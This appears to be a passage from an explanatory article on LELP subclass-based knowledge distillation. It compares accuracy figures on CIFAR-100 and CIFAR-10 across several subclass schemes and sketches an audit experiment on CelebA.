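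The choice of subclasses still matters. Loo and colleagues also tried completely random directions, and LELP almost always did better, though its advantage shrank as the number of subclasses grew. Poor clusters could even lower accuracy. With a different student network on the CIFAR-100 task, k-means clusters gave 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.2 per cent for ordinary distillation.

The best argument that meaningful subclasses help is that a student trained on CIFAR-100's 100 real categories reached 86.4 per cent on the even/odd task, well above every method in the table. But those labels contain information that the teacher never had, which is how the student could beat the teacher's 78.7 per cent. And in one test with CIFAR-10, the student trained on the real categories scored 93.2 per cent, lower than the 94.0 per cent scored by LELP's student.

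For CelebA, the comparison would need one trained teacher and several ways of dividing its feature space, each with ten subclasses of similar size per sex. One split could follow random directions, another the directions LELP finds, and a third CelebA's labels for hair colour and other attributes. An auditor would then train about ten students on each split. If the students trained on random directions did as well as the rest, the extra numbers would be enough to explain the gain. If the students trained on the attribute split did best, the auditor would still have to rule out the added labels as the cause, for example by using a probe to predict the attributes from the teacher's features and replacing the labels with those predictions.
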